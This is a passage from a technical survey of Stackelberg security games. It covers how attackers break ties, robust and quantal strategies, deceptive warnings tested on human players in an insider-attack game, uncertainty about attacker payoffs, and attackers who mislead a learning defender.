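These figures were also raised by how Guo and colleagues drew the payoffs, using whole numbers from 0 to 5 for rewards and from −5 to 0 for penalties. A target causes trouble only if the largest margin by which the attacker can prefer it is exactly zero, so that it can tie for best but never be his only best choice. Raising both of his payoffs at a target by 0.01 raises this margin by exactly 0.01, so if payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, the chance that it is exactly zero is zero. Whole numbers in these ranges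 give only 36 possible pairs of attacker payoffs for as many as 800 targets, so exact coincidences were common. An agency that scored its targets on such a short scale would run into the same coincidences. In the game with two routes, all the attacker's payoffs differ, but the trouble still depends on target 2 being worth exactly the average of targets 1 and 3.

This agrees with von Stengel and Zamir's result that in generic games, which exclude such coincidences, the interval of leader payoffs is a single point. But the problem can still matter in these games. If we add 0.01 to both of the attacker's payoffs at target 2 in the game with four routes, the defender can keep her equilibrium odds and the attacker will strictly prefer target 2. His preference is only 0.01, however, and no other odds can make it larger. If we subtract 0.01 instead, target 2 is never a best response, and the defender's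 predicted value falls from −1/3 to −1/2.

Researchers still use the favourable rule as a standard assumption. *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker--Defender Attrition Game* (2025) adopts it for a game over several rounds, but notes that the defender's values and policy in later rounds could differ under the weak rule. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) defines the defender's payoff under both rules for each arrangement of sensors, so she can see how much her payoff depends on how ties are broken. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) finds the same difficulty when the follower cares about risk as well as his average payoff. In one of its examples, the leader's best outcome requires the follower to mix two actions evenly. Whenever another commitment gives him a single best response, that response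 is one of the two actions alone, so the leader can't get him to mix by moving slightly away from her best commitment.

### Breaking the tie by a visible margin

Even where every target is inducible, the attacker may overlook a tiny difference in payoff. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) assume that, among the responses that give him less than $\delta$ below his best payoff, he picks the one that is worst for the leader. The leader looks for the strategy that maximises her payoff under this rule, and they prove that such a strategy exists for every positive $\delta$. COBRA made a similar assumption for the pirate game.

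In the earlier game with one guard and two targets, the defender has to make target 2 better for the attacker than target 1 by at least $\delta$. This requires a coverage of $2/3+\delta/6$ at target 1 and gives her $-2/3-\delta/6$. If $\delta$ is 0.1, she gets −0.68 instead of the predicted −0.67. Once $\delta$ reaches 2/7, keeping the attacker away from target 1 gives her no more than the maximin strategy, so she uses that instead and gets −5/7, or about −0.71, whichever target he chooses.

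How much the defender loses by protecting herself this way depends on how strongly she can make the attacker prefer each target. Each target has a largest margin by which she can make the attacker prefer it to all the others, and Gan and colleagues define the game's inducibility gap as the smallest of these margins. If this gap $\Delta$ is positive, she can play her equilibrium strategy most of the time and, with probability $\delta/\Delta$, a strategy under which the attacker prefers her favoured response by at least $\Delta$. This gives her the margin of $\delta$ she needs, and she loses at most $\delta/\Delta$ times the range of her payoffs, so the loss disappears as $\delta$ approaches zero. In the game with four routes, the inducibility gap is zero, so this argument does not limit her loss.

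The robust strategy is much harder to compute than the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Gan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no method can approximate it in time that is polynomial in both the size of the game and the precision required. They also give an approximation method that runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential.

### What random tie-breaking costs

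Rather than assume the worst tie-break, Rahman and colleagues calculate what the equilibrium strategy earns against a quantal attacker, who chooses better targets more often but gives tied targets equal probability. Suppose that $k$ targets tie, and that attacks on them give the defender payoffs of $D_1, D_2, \dots, D_k$, listed from best to worst. If every other target is worth at least $\eta$ less to the attacker, each is at most $e^{-\lambda\eta}$ times as likely to be attacked as a tied one. As $\lambda$ grows and he becomes more rational, these attacks disappear, but he still spreads the rest evenly over the tied targets. Her realised value therefore approaches the average of their payoffs, and the prediction overstates it by

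$$D_1-\frac{D_1+D_2+\cdots+D_k}{k}.$$

This is zero only if all the tied targets give the defender the same payoff. It is 1/6 in the two-target game and 1/4 in the four-route game. The same formula applies to a perfectly rational attacker who picks uniformly at random among equally good targets.

The way the follower breaks ties often makes a considerable difference to the leader's payoff. Bulinski and colleagues fix the follower's payoffs, draw the leader's at random from a range between $-W$ and $W$, and consider the gap between the leader's best and worst payoffs among the follower's tied responses. When $W$ is large, the probability that the leader's best commitment is mixed and this gap is no more than $\Delta$ is at most proportional to $\Delta/W$. Mixed equilibria in which a bad tie-break barely lowers the leader's payoff are therefore rare when the leader's payoffs vary widely.

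Rahman and colleagues tested their formula on a simulated network of 16 machines. The defender places a decoy on one machine, and the attacker chooses a machine to attack. If he picks the one with the decoy, she catches him. The network contains eight real software vulnerabilities, most of them on two or three duplicate machines, such as a main server and its backup. The payoffs come from a standard system for scoring the severity of vulnerabilities.

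In the main game, the equilibrium strategy puts decoys only on three servers with the Log4Shell flaw and two network gateways with the Ripple20 flaws. All five are equally attractive to the attacker. The predicted value of −76.92 assumes an attack on a server, but an attack on a gateway gives the defender about −78.2. If each server gives her −76.92, the average over the five machines is −77.43. In the simulations, she got between −77.41 and −77.45 at every level of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 50.

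The same network produced a much larger gap under an older version of the scoring system. At equilibrium, the attacker was indifferent between nine machines, which gave the defender payoffs from −63.1 to −91.7. The predicted value was −63.1 and the realised value about −80, a difference of roughly 17 points. The tied machines included ones as different as a web server and a physical sensor, so they were not all duplicates.

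### The quantal Stackelberg equilibrium

Rahman and colleagues use the name quantal Stackelberg equilibrium for the odds that maximise the defender's payoff against a quantal attacker. BRQR searches for the same odds. The equilibrium needs no tie-breaking rule because the quantal formula gives a single attack probability for each target.

As $\lambda$ grows, the value of the strategy optimised for $\lambda$ approaches the value of the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, provided that the defender can get arbitrarily close to that value with a strategy that leaves the attacker only one best response. The defender can then get close to the predicted value, though not by playing the equilibrium strategy itself. In the main game, the strategy optimised for $\lambda=50$ earned about −76.96 against an attacker with that $\lambda$, almost exactly the predicted −76.92, while the equilibrium strategy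 earned −77.45 against the same attacker.

As the attacker becomes more rational, the defender's best payoff can fall and then partly recover. In the game with two targets, it falls from −0.61 when $\lambda$ is 1 to about −0.71 when $\lambda$ is 10, then rises to close to −0.67 when $\lambda$ is very large. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern in a network of eight machines, where an attacker with a $\lambda$ of 0.5 did more damage than a nearly random or a nearly perfect one. A moderately rational attacker is good enough to find the valuable targets but too erratic for the defender to steer with small differences between them.

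A quantal attacker chooses one target nine times as often as another when his payoffs from the two differ by about $2.2/\lambda$. This is 2.9 points at the $\lambda$ of 0.76 fitted to the students in the pirate experiment. If the defender created that difference by moving coverage from door 7 evenly to the other tied doors, her payoff at door 7 would fall by about 2.3 points, far more than she loses from the tie.

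In the main network game, the defender can avoid most of the loss with very small changes to her strategy. The quantal strategy for $\lambda=2$ places decoys on the same five machines as the equilibrium strategy, with almost the same probabilities. The small changes bring the payoffs from the tied machines closer together, so it matters less which of them the attacker picks.

### How large the gains are

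The quantal strategy beat the equilibrium strategy 144 times, by 0.03 to 0.49 points in the main game, always against attackers who followed quantal response. These attackers divided their attacks evenly among tied machines, so they never broke ties in the defender's favour.

The test against 18 attackers, with its 12 wins and four narrow losses, is more informative because the attackers handled ties differently. With the slightly different costs used here, the equilibrium strategy had a predicted value of −77.55. It earned exactly that against the attacker who happened to choose the target it relied on. Against one who considered every machine within half a point of his best and chose the worst of these for the defender, it earned as little as −78.87. The quantal strategy earned about −77.8 against both, and it did better than the equilibrium strategy against every attacker with normally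 distributed errors. A defender who used the quantal strategy would give up about a quarter of a point if ties went her way, to avoid losing more than a point if they went against her.

The gains of 46 to 175 percent come only from the separate test in which the researchers changed the game's parameters in 25 ways and rescaled the payoffs each time, although the paper's abstract mentions these gains together with the 144 comparisons. For each version of the game, the researchers averaged the defender's payoff over four values of $\lambda$ and expressed the improvement as a percentage of the equilibrium strategy's payoff.

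Such percentages depend on where zero is on the payoff scale. Adding the same amount to all of the defender's payoffs doesn't change which strategies are best or the differences between their average payoffs, but it can turn a small percentage into a large one. In the main game, the quantal strategy for $\lambda=2$ averaged −77.25 and the equilibrium strategy −77.44, an improvement of 0.19 points, or about 0.25 percent. If every payoff were 77.22 points higher, the same improvement would be 86 percent.

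The paper's tables don't support the larger figures for the main game. In one series of the 25 versions, Rahman and colleagues multiply the original costs by factors from a quarter to four and report gains of 84 to 88 percent for all of them. That range of factors should include the original game, but the payoffs listed for it elsewhere in the paper give a gain of 0.25 percent. Even in the game with the gap of 17 points, the improvement is only about 18 percent, from roughly −80 to −65.5. The paper doesn't list the payoffs behind the percentages, so readers can't check whether the rescaling explains the difference.

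## Deceptive warnings added to the equilibrium and how people reacted

The equilibrium calculation assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour when he chooses a target. *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2015) describes a scheme that relies on another such tie-break after he has chosen. The defender can warn him that a guard is watching his target, and some of these warnings are false. He can then go ahead or withdraw, and withdrawing gives both players 0. The scheme, known as peSSE (strong Stackelberg equilibrium with persuasion), exploits the fact that surveillance can show the attacker how often a guard is present, but only the defender knows whether one is there today.

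### How often to bluff

Suppose a target has a coverage of 0.4, and an attack there gives the attacker 4 if it is unguarded and −4 if it is guarded. Without warnings, his expected payoff from attacking is 0.8, so he always attacks. If the defender warned him only when a guard was there, he would withdraw when warned and succeed whenever he got no warning. She therefore also warns him two thirds of the time when there is no guard. He then gets a true warning 40 percent of the time and a false one another 40 percent, so a warned attacker is as likely to meet a guard as not, and his expected payoff from attacking is 0. The theory assumes that he withdraws in this case, so he attacks only when he gets no warning, which is one time in five.

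For a target with coverage $c$ that is worth attacking without warnings, the share of unguarded occasions on which she bluffs is

$$\frac{c\,|U_a^{c}|}{(1-c)\,U_a^{u}},$$

where $U_a^{c}$ and $U_a^{u}$ are the attacker's payoffs when the target is covered and uncovered. Suppose that the defender loses 4 from a successful attack and gains 1 from catching the attacker. The scheme then gives these results:

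| | No warnings | He withdraws when warned | He ignores warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Successful attacks | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Attacker's payoff | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Defender's payoff | −2.0 | −0.8 | −2.0 |

The attacker gets 0.8 in every column, so the defender's whole gain depends on how he breaks a tie. Xu and colleagues give the usual reply that she can shift the odds slightly to make withdrawing strictly better for him. She can always do this here by bluffing a little less often, but she can't always do it in the games with fixed patrol routes. A shift large enough for him to notice lowers her payoff more. She has to cut her bluffing from 67 to 40 percent of unguarded occasions to make going ahead after a warning worth −1 to him. He then attacks 36 percent of the time and her payoff is −1.44, which is still better than −2.0.

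The gain can be large when the defender has slightly too few guards. In the paper's main example, nine air marshals protect 20 identical flights, so each flight has a coverage of 0.45. The attacker gets 1 for attacking an unguarded flight and −1 for a guarded one, so he expects only 0.1 from an attack. The defender gets −2 if the attacked flight is unguarded and 1 if it is guarded, so she expects −0.65. If the captain announces a marshal on every guarded flight and on nine elevenths of the unguarded ones, an attacker who heeds the announcement attacks one time in ten, and the defender's expected payoff rises to −0.2.

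The defender has to keep to the announced rate of bluffing. Once the attacker believes the warnings, she would like to warn him every time, but he would then have no reason to believe them.

### When warnings help

Warnings gain the defender nothing in a zero-sum game. If she gained 4 from catching the attacker in the first example, instead of 1, she would get −0.8 with or without warnings, because each attack she deterred would be as likely to have ended in a capture as in a loss. For a target the attacker wants to hit, warnings help when

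$$\frac{|U_d^{u}|}{U_d^{c}}>\frac{U_a^{u}}{|U_a^{c}|},$$

assuming that she loses from a successful attack and gains from a capture. Her loss from a success has to be larger, relative to her gain from a capture, than his gain is relative to his loss. If he would rather stay away and the inequality is reversed, she can use signals to lure him into an attack instead, as with a decoy that she doesn't mind losing.

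Xu and colleagues also show that the defender may do better with coverage that differs from the ordinary equilibrium. Without warnings, guarding a target more can lower her payoff. Suppose an attack on an unguarded target gives the attacker 1 and the defender −1, while an attack on a guarded target gives him −1 and her 2. At a coverage of 0.4, he attacks and both expect 0.2. At 0.6, he stays away and both get 0. Once she can choose her signals, extra coverage never lowers her payoff, so the calculation needs at most two linear programs per target. In simulations of more than 20,000 random games, warnings raised her payoff, especially where it had been negative, but the attackers in the model broke every tie in her favour.

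### The Insider Attack Game

To see what people do, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Southern California built an online game in which the player is an employee stealing data from company computers. Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) report the main experiment in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*. Two security analysts watch six computers, with coverage set by the ordinary strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The player picks a computer, sees a message that may include a warning, and decides whether to go ahead. After five practice attempts, the player completes four rounds of 25 attempts, with six new computers in each round.

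The first round used the rewards, penalties and coverage in this table. The last two columns follow from the bluffing formula.

| Computer | Reward | Penalty | Coverage | Chance of a false warning when unwatched | Attempts with no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.22 | 14% | 67% |
| 2 | 8 | −5 | 0.51 | 65% | 17% |
| 3 | 9 | −9 | 0.42 | 72% | 16% |
| 4 | 9 | −10 | 0.40 | 74% | 16% |
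| 5 | 2 | −6 | 0.08 | 26% | 68% |
| 6 | 5 | −5 | 0.36 | 56% | 28% |

Each computer is worth about 1.4 points to an attacker who ignores the warnings. On average across the computers and rounds, the scheme gives a warning on two thirds of attempts, and half of the warnings are false.

The players were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who received $1 plus a bonus of two cents per point, with the bonus capped at $4.50. One group got no warnings. Another got warnings and knew that some were false, and a third also saw how often the warning for a given computer was false.

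| Group | Players | Predicted attack rate | Observed attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 96 | 100% | 98.4% |
| Warnings | 98 | 33% | 79.4% |
| Warnings with the rate of false ones | 96 | 33% | 81.1% |

Players who saw a warning still attacked about 72 percent of the time, whether it was true or false. Almost half of the players attacked on more than 95 percent of attempts. Knowing the exact rate of false warnings made no significant difference, so having to guess the rate does not by itself explain why people attacked.

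Most of this behaviour did little to reduce the players' scores. The researchers had set the expected value of attacking after a warning slightly below 0, so a player who always attacked could expect almost as many points as one who withdrew at every warning. Total points did not differ between the three groups. The experiment shows that people don't reliably break a near-tie in the defender's favour, which earlier experiments without warnings had also found. It is little evidence of how people would respond to a warning that made attacking clearly unprofitable.

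The warnings still helped. Without them, players attacked nearly every unwatched computer they chose. With them, players attacked about 80 percent of the time when the computer was unwatched, though the theory predicts 50 percent. The defender's score in these studies is minus the number of successful attacks, so every attack that a false warning prevents counts as a gain, and failing to catch an attacker does not lower the score. But the warnings deterred roughly as many attacks that would have failed as attacks that would have succeeded, so a defender who valued catching an attacker as much as preventing a theft would have gained almost nothing.

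The three groups also played at different times, so the comparison is weaker than one with random assignment. But the gap of almost 20 percentage points between players with and without warnings is too large to explain easily by a change in who signed up.

### Choices from remembered outcomes

Before any people played, Cranford, Lebiere and colleagues (2018), in *Learning about Cyber Deception through Simulations*, tried to predict their behaviour with a model based on instance-based learning. According to this theory, people choose by recalling the results of similar past decisions. Each memory, or instance, records the computer's reward, penalty and coverage, whether there was a warning, what the player did and what he got. To judge an attack, the model takes a weighted average of past outcomes:

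$$V=\sum_i P_iV_i .$$

$V_i$ is the outcome stored in memory $i$. The weight $P_i$ depends on how recent and frequent the memory is and how similar it is to the present case, with some random noise. In this first version of the model, a memory twice as old counts a quarter as much, other things being equal. The model attacks if $V$ is above 0 and otherwise withdraws.

In 1,000 simulated games, these attackers went ahead with the attack just under half the time under peSSE. The rate settled at about 60 to 65 percent in most rounds when all warnings were truthful, and was close to 100 percent with no warnings. The 2021 human experiment had no group that received only truthful warnings, so the evidence that adding false warnings works better than using only truthful ones comes from this simulation.

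People attacked far more than the model predicted, and the researchers revised it after seeing their data. The original version used the computer's reward, penalty and coverage again when deciding how to respond to a warning. The new version uses only the warning at that point, because the message on the screen hid the other information. It now stores what the player expected to happen as well as what did happen.

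The stored expectations produce a confirmation bias, making a player slow to accept evidence against his earlier belief. Suppose a player remembers one attack after a warning, which earned him 4 points, and gives all his memories equal weight. He attacks again and loses 4. If he stores only outcomes, their average is 0, so he withdraws at the next warning. If he also stores his expectation of 4 before the second attack, the average of 4, 4 and −4 is about 1.3, so he attacks again. The average is still slightly positive after another loss of 4, so he withdraws only after a third loss. The same process can keep a pessimistic player from attacking, since his low expectations also become memories.

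Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models*, report that the model attacked about 49 percent of the time without stored expectations and about 79 percent with them. The version with stored expectations also reproduced the range from players who nearly always attacked to those who often withdrew. For the group that saw the rate of false warnings, the model matched people's choices better when it ignored that rate. These results make confirmation bias a plausible explanation, but the researchers added it to the model to fit people's choices in this game, so the close match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

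Some players may simply have ignored the warnings. In a later experiment, almost a quarter of those who attacked at least 95 percent of the time said they had done so. A version of the model that left out the warnings attacked 96 percent of the time, because the computers are worth attacking on average.

### Fewer warnings

If people attack despite false warnings, the defender can change how often the warnings are false. Cooney, Wang and colleagues tried this in *Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone*, using a model fitted to players' choices. The resulting strategy gave more warnings, because players who saw none almost always attacked. New players facing this strategy attacked more often, and the defender did significantly worse than under peSSE.

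The researchers then reduced the number of warnings without changing the share that were false. The defender now sometimes stays silent when an analyst is watching, so an attacker who gets no warning can still be caught. Cooney, Vayanos and colleagues (2019), in *Warning Time*, call this two-way deception. In the example with a coverage of 0.4, sending three quarters of the usual warnings changes the odds as follows:

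| | Warned, guarded | Warned, unguarded | Silent, guarded | Silent, unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| peSSE | 40% | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Three quarters of the warnings | 30% | 30% | 10% | 30% |

Rarer warnings are worse for the defender against an attacker who always heeds them, because successful attacks rise from 20 to 30 percent. They help the defender only if they are more persuasive. If people go ahead after 72 percent of peSSE's warnings, about 49 percent of attempts succeed. The defender does better than that with rarer warnings if people go ahead after fewer than about 63 percent of them.

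In the experiments, people heeded the rarer warnings more often. A uniform reduction to three quarters gave the defender a significantly better total score than peSSE, which did significantly better than no warnings. But the uniform reduction did worse than peSSE in the last round, because players attacked so often when they saw no warning.

Cooney and colleagues did better by choosing a separate warning frequency for each computer. They trained a decision tree and a neural network on 17,786 decisions players made after seeing a warning, then searched for the frequencies that gave the defender the best score. The best frequency was close to peSSE's for a computer with a reward of 5 and a penalty of 3, but closer to half for a riskier one with a reward of 8 and a penalty of 9. The neural network's scheme beat peSSE significantly in all four rounds. In the last round, it sent about as many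 warnings as peSSE but still did better, which the researchers attribute to trust built by sending fewer warnings earlier.

They also report that players under peSSE gradually became more willing to withdraw. In their 2021 study, Cranford and colleagues found only a slight decline in attacks, with no significant difference between rounds, so any learning under the original scheme was small.

### Warnings tuned to the individual

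A fixed scheme can't regain the trust of a player who has attacked despite several false warnings and stopped believing them. In *Adaptive Cyber Deception*, Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues tested 99 people on a scheme that switches between blocks of ten attempts with only truthful warnings and blocks with peSSE's mixture of truthful and false warnings. Everyone started with a truthful block. Before each later block, the program used the player's past choices to estimate how likely he was to attack after a warning. Truthful warnings leave every unwatched computer open to attack, so the program chose them when the attacks they would prevent later outweighed the extra attacks they would allow now.

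Players heeded the warnings more often than under peSSE, but the defender's score improved only marginally. About 44 percent of them still attacked on at least 95 percent of attempts. The program gave these players almost nothing but truthful warnings, and they kept attacking even though every warned attack in those blocks failed. Indifference can't explain this, because they lost points each time.

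For the other 56 percent, attack rates and the defender's score were close to what the model had predicted. This doesn't show that the scheme worked on them, because the researchers divided the players by how often they had attacked, and those who attacked less would have given the defender a better score under any scheme. The share who attacked almost every time was also about the same as under peSSE.

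Cranford and colleagues tested a more ambitious version only in simulation. It runs the memory model alongside each player and corrects the model's memories after every choice. On data from 100 earlier players, the model predicted 86 to 91 percent of decisions correctly, compared with about 79 percent for always predicting an attack.

The proposed scheme uses these predictions to decide whether to show a warning. It chooses the option that makes the player more likely to attack if an analyst is watching and can catch them, and less likely to attack if nobody is watching. In the simulation, this reduced attacks by only 2.7 percent compared with people's behaviour under peSSE, but moved more of them to watched computers.

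An attacker who worked out this rule could use it to tell whether an analyst was watching. The message that usually made him more willing to attack would mean that one was, and the other message would mean that the computer was open. Under peSSE, knowing the rule doesn't help him, because the calculation already assumes that he knows it. The personalised scheme gives up this protection to exploit habits that he may notice and change.

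### Warnings that people miss

Attackers may also overlook a warning or think they saw one when there was none. Cranford, Ou and colleagues, in *Accounting for Uncertainty in Deceptive Signaling for Cybersecurity*, adjust peSSE for this with a method called Confusion Signaling. If the attacker misses a share $\kappa$ of warnings and imagines one on a share $\lambda$ of the occasions when there is none, the defender should bluff on unguarded occasions at the rate

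$$\frac{c(1-\kappa)\,|U_a^{c}|-(1-c)\lambda\,U_a^{u}}{(1-c)(1-\kappa-\lambda)\,U_a^{u}},$$

as long as $\kappa+\lambda$ is below 1 and the result lies between 0 and 1. In the example with a coverage of 0.4, suppose he misses 30 percent of warnings and imagines one 10 percent of the time. The original scheme would make going ahead after a perceived warning worth about 0.14 to him, so even a perfectly rational attacker would ignore it. Reducing the bluffing rate from 67 to 61 percent brings the value back to 0.

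The researchers tested the method on 101 people with these error rates, which they simulated by removing or adding warnings. Players attacked less often than in the earlier peSSE experiment, and far fewer attacked almost every time. But the paper reports a lower expected utility for the defender in the first two rounds and about the same in the last two. It defines her utility as minus the number of successful attacks, so a lower value should mean that more attacks succeeded, although fewer attacks would normally mean fewer successes. The comparison also can't show whether the adjustment itself helped, because no group played the original peSSE with missing and added warnings.

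The instructions had told players that they could trust a message without a warning, but some warnings were missing, so players sometimes attacked after such a message and were caught. Unexpectedly, they still attacked at a high rate when they saw no warning, but became more cautious when they did see one. To reproduce this, Cranford and colleagues changed the model again so that it stores a surprising loss of this kind as if there had been a warning and gives it extra weight in memory.

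## Wrong payoffs and attackers who mislead the defender

The defender can mislead the attacker with warnings, but she can also be wrong about his payoffs, either by accident or because he deliberately behaves so that she learns the wrong ones. Even knowing his true payoffs helps her little if he attacks the same target whatever she commits to.

### Errors in the attacker's payoffs

In the game with one guard and two targets, the equilibrium coverage of 2/3 at target 1 is based on an unguarded target 1 being worth 3 to the attacker. If it is actually worth 3.1, he attacks target 1, and the defender gets −1 instead of the predicted −0.67. If it is worth 2.9, he attacks target 2 as predicted, and she loses less than 0.01 compared with the best coverage for his true payoffs. She therefore loses much more by underestimating target 1's value to him than by overestimating it.

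Bulinski and colleagues found that in games with a mixed equilibrium, the follower almost always has an alternative response that harms the leader. In most of these games, therefore, the slightest error in the follower's payoffs can tip him towards that response.

*Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* lists several ways to allow for such errors. In one, the defender gives a range for each payoff and chooses the coverage with the best worst case. In another, she minimises her largest possible regret, which is how far she falls short of what she could have had if she had known his payoffs. Suppose she knows only that an unguarded target 1 is worth between 2 and 4 to him:

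| How she chooses | Coverage of target 1 | Her worst payoff | Her largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, assuming 3 | 0.667 | −1.00 | 0.33 |
| Best worst case | 0.714 | −0.71 | 0.11 |
| Smallest regret | 0.700 | −0.80 | 0.10 |

The coverage with the best worst case is the maximin strategy, so the range is too wide to improve the defender's guarantee. Narrowing it to between 2.5 and 3.5 would let her guarantee about −0.69 with a coverage just above 0.692. The regret criterion gives a lower worst-case payoff because regret also includes what she loses by guarding target 1 too heavily when the attacker values it little.

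The defender may also be unsure how likely each set of payoffs is. Distributionally robust commitment protects her against the worst of several plausible probability distributions.

*A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (2026) applies the regret criterion to an attacker whose budget the defender doesn't know. The strategy with the smallest worst-case regret falls at most 3.28 points short of the best choice for the actual budget. Among strategies optimised for a single budget, the one for a budget of 11 has the smallest worst-case regret, at 4.16. The one for a budget of 25 can fall short by 26.28, so preparing for a stronger attacker is not always the cautious choice.

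### An attacker already inside the network

The defender may also be wrong about where an attack starts. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) models an intruder already inside a computer network who moves towards a critical machine while the defender is away. She places a limited number of detectors and returns at random times. In the simulations, he makes two moves per unit of time on average and she returns once, so the probability that he completes $n$ moves before she returns is $(2/3)^n$, or 44 percent for two moves and 13 percent for five.

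His starting point therefore matters a great deal. The defender assumes that he is equally likely to be at any machine she can protect, but Kouam and Rass don't test how much she loses if this is wrong. They concentrate on what he knows about the detectors. He may see exactly where the detectors are, know nothing and treat every placement as equally likely, or have uncertain beliefs. When his beliefs are uncertain, Kouam and Rass draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. They assume that the defender knows this distribution because she shapes his beliefs through controlled leaks.

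Kouam and Rass give a six-node example with one detector. From node A, the attacker can reach the target through B, through C, or by a longer path through D and E. If he meets no detector, he succeeds with probability 0.80 on either short path and 0.35 on the long one. They report that the attacker's average success rate is 0.80 against the Stackelberg choice and 0.60 against the choice based on uncertain beliefs.

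The first figure assumes that the attacker sees the detector. Wherever the defender puts it, he can take an open short path, so he succeeds with probability 0.80 for all four placements. The second figure assumes that he doesn't see it and always goes through B. He then succeeds with probability 0 if the detector is at B and 0.80 if it is at C, D or E, which averages to 0.60. The recommended defence is to protect B, which would stop him every time, so the average doesn't describe that defence.

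Most of the difference therefore comes from changing what the attacker knows. The rest depends on which of the tied Stackelberg placements the defender uses. One of them is to protect B, which is also the belief-based choice against an attacker who goes through B, so the two strategies do equally well in that case. Kouam and Rass deal with this case by assuming different beliefs, under which the attacker goes through C instead.

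The attacker's beliefs in the example are also reversed, because he goes through B despite thinking it slightly more likely than C to have the detector. If he thinks the probabilities are 0.35 at B and 0.15 at C, for example, the paper's formula gives him a success rate of 0.52 through B and 0.68 through C. He should go through C, where a detector at B would not stop him. Swapping the two beliefs fixes the example.

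The general result behind it is sound. An attacker who acts on beliefs can't do better than one who sees everything, so a defender can hold the attacker's average success to the Stackelberg value or less, but only if she knows the distribution of his beliefs.

The defender could avoid this requirement by randomising. Kouam and Rass allow only fixed placements, arguing that network defenders need clear decisions and find random ones hard to carry out. If she put the detector at B or C with equal probability, the attacker would succeed with probability 0.40 on either short path and 0.35 on the long one. He could then do no better than 0.40 even if he knew the odds, and this is better for her than either published average. A fixed detector at B also gives 0.40 if his beliefs are equally likely to send him through B or C, but 0.80 if he finds out where it is.

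In the case studies, the effect of the attacker's knowledge depends on the shape of the network. On a mobile industrial robot with 16 nodes, most attacks pass through a few bottlenecks, and all three assumptions about the attacker's knowledge lead to the same detector placements. Five detectors reduce his success rate to 0.025, compared with 0.167 if the defender guards the shortest paths. In a test network with 33 nodes and many alternative routes, the three assumptions lead to different placements, and the Stackelberg placement does worse against an attacker with uncertain beliefs than the placement designed for that attacker. The best placements of five detectors in this network reduce the attacker's success rate to 0.09, compared with 0.275 for guarding the shortest paths. Neither comparison includes a defender who randomises according to an equilibrium.

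### Teaching the defender the wrong payoffs

The defender can try to learn the attacker's true payoffs instead of planning for a range of them. Several algorithms try a series of commitments, observe which target the attacker chooses each time, and work out the best commitment from his responses. They assume that he responds honestly, but *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) showed that he can gain by responding as if he had different payoffs.

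The example has one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack succeeds and nothing if it fails. The attacker gains 3 if he succeeds at A, 1 if he succeeds at B, and nothing if he fails.

| Attacker's behaviour | Learned coverage of A and B | His payoff from attacking A | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Acts as if A were worth 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.50 | −0.50 |

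The attacker doubles his payoff by hiding his interest in A. He can attack A without revealing that interest, because when both targets have equal coverage, an attacker who valued each at 1 would be willing to attack either.

The defender's loss of 0.25 depends on how an honest attacker would have broken the tie. If he had chosen B, she would have got −0.75, and the deception would have helped her. The usual small adjustment to her odds keeps an honest attacker from choosing B.

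The false payoffs in this example make the game zero-sum, so the defender learns to play her maximin strategy, which she could have calculated without observing the attacker. Gan and colleagues prove that inducing this strategy is always one of the attacker's best options. If the maximin strategy gives every target some coverage but none full coverage, it is the only strategy he would want her to learn.

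The defender can always fall back on her maximin payoff, so whatever type the attacker imitates, the commitment she learns must give her at least that payoff from the attack she expects. In the example, the target he attacks must therefore have a coverage of at least 0.5. If he acts as if the game were zero-sum, she uses this minimum at both targets, and he can attack the one he actually prefers.

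In the game of pirates and treasure with the first set of payoffs, the same deception would raise the attacker's payoff from 1.38 to 5 and lower the defender's from the predicted 0.38 to −1.

The model leaves out what the attacker loses while the defender is learning, when he may have to attack targets he doesn't want. A single patient attacker might accept these losses. Independent poachers have less reason to, since each would bear his own losses from misleading the rangers while all of them shared the benefit. The model also assumes that the attacker keeps acting as the false type after the defender has finished learning. If he switched to his true best response, he might gain more for a while, but she would notice.

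### Committing to a policy

The attacker gains because he can predict how the defender will use the payoffs she learns. Gan and colleagues therefore let her commit in advance to a policy that sets her strategy for each type he might appear to be. He knows the policy and imitates whichever type benefits him most.

Suppose the attacker in the example can be only one of two types, one that values A at 3 and one that values it at 1. If he appears to value A at 1, the defender covers A with probability 0.50 and B with probability 0.49. To keep up that appearance, he has to attack B, where his true payoff is only 0.51. If he appears to value A at 3, the probabilities are 0.74 and 0.26, which makes A his best target and gives him 0.78. He now does better by being honest, and she gets −0.26, almost as much as if he could not deceive her.

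More possible types make this harder. If the attacker might also value A at 2, an attacker who values it at 3 can imitate that type, against which the best coverage of A is only 2/3. The defender could prevent this deception from working by making that type attack B as well, but she would lose too much when the attacker really was that type. Her best policy is to cover A 2/3 of the time for both types. Against an attacker who values A at 3, she then gets −1/3, which is worse than the −1/4 she would get if he were honest but better than the −1/2 she would get if she ignored the deception.

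To compare policies, Gan and colleagues first shift the defender's payoffs so that none is negative. For each attacker type, they then divide her payoff under a policy by what she would get if that attacker were honest, and they score the policy by its smallest ratio. The best policy for the three types scores 8/9. The worst-case payoff alone would be a poor measure, because no policy gives her more than the maximin payoff against an attacker whose true payoffs make the game zero-sum.

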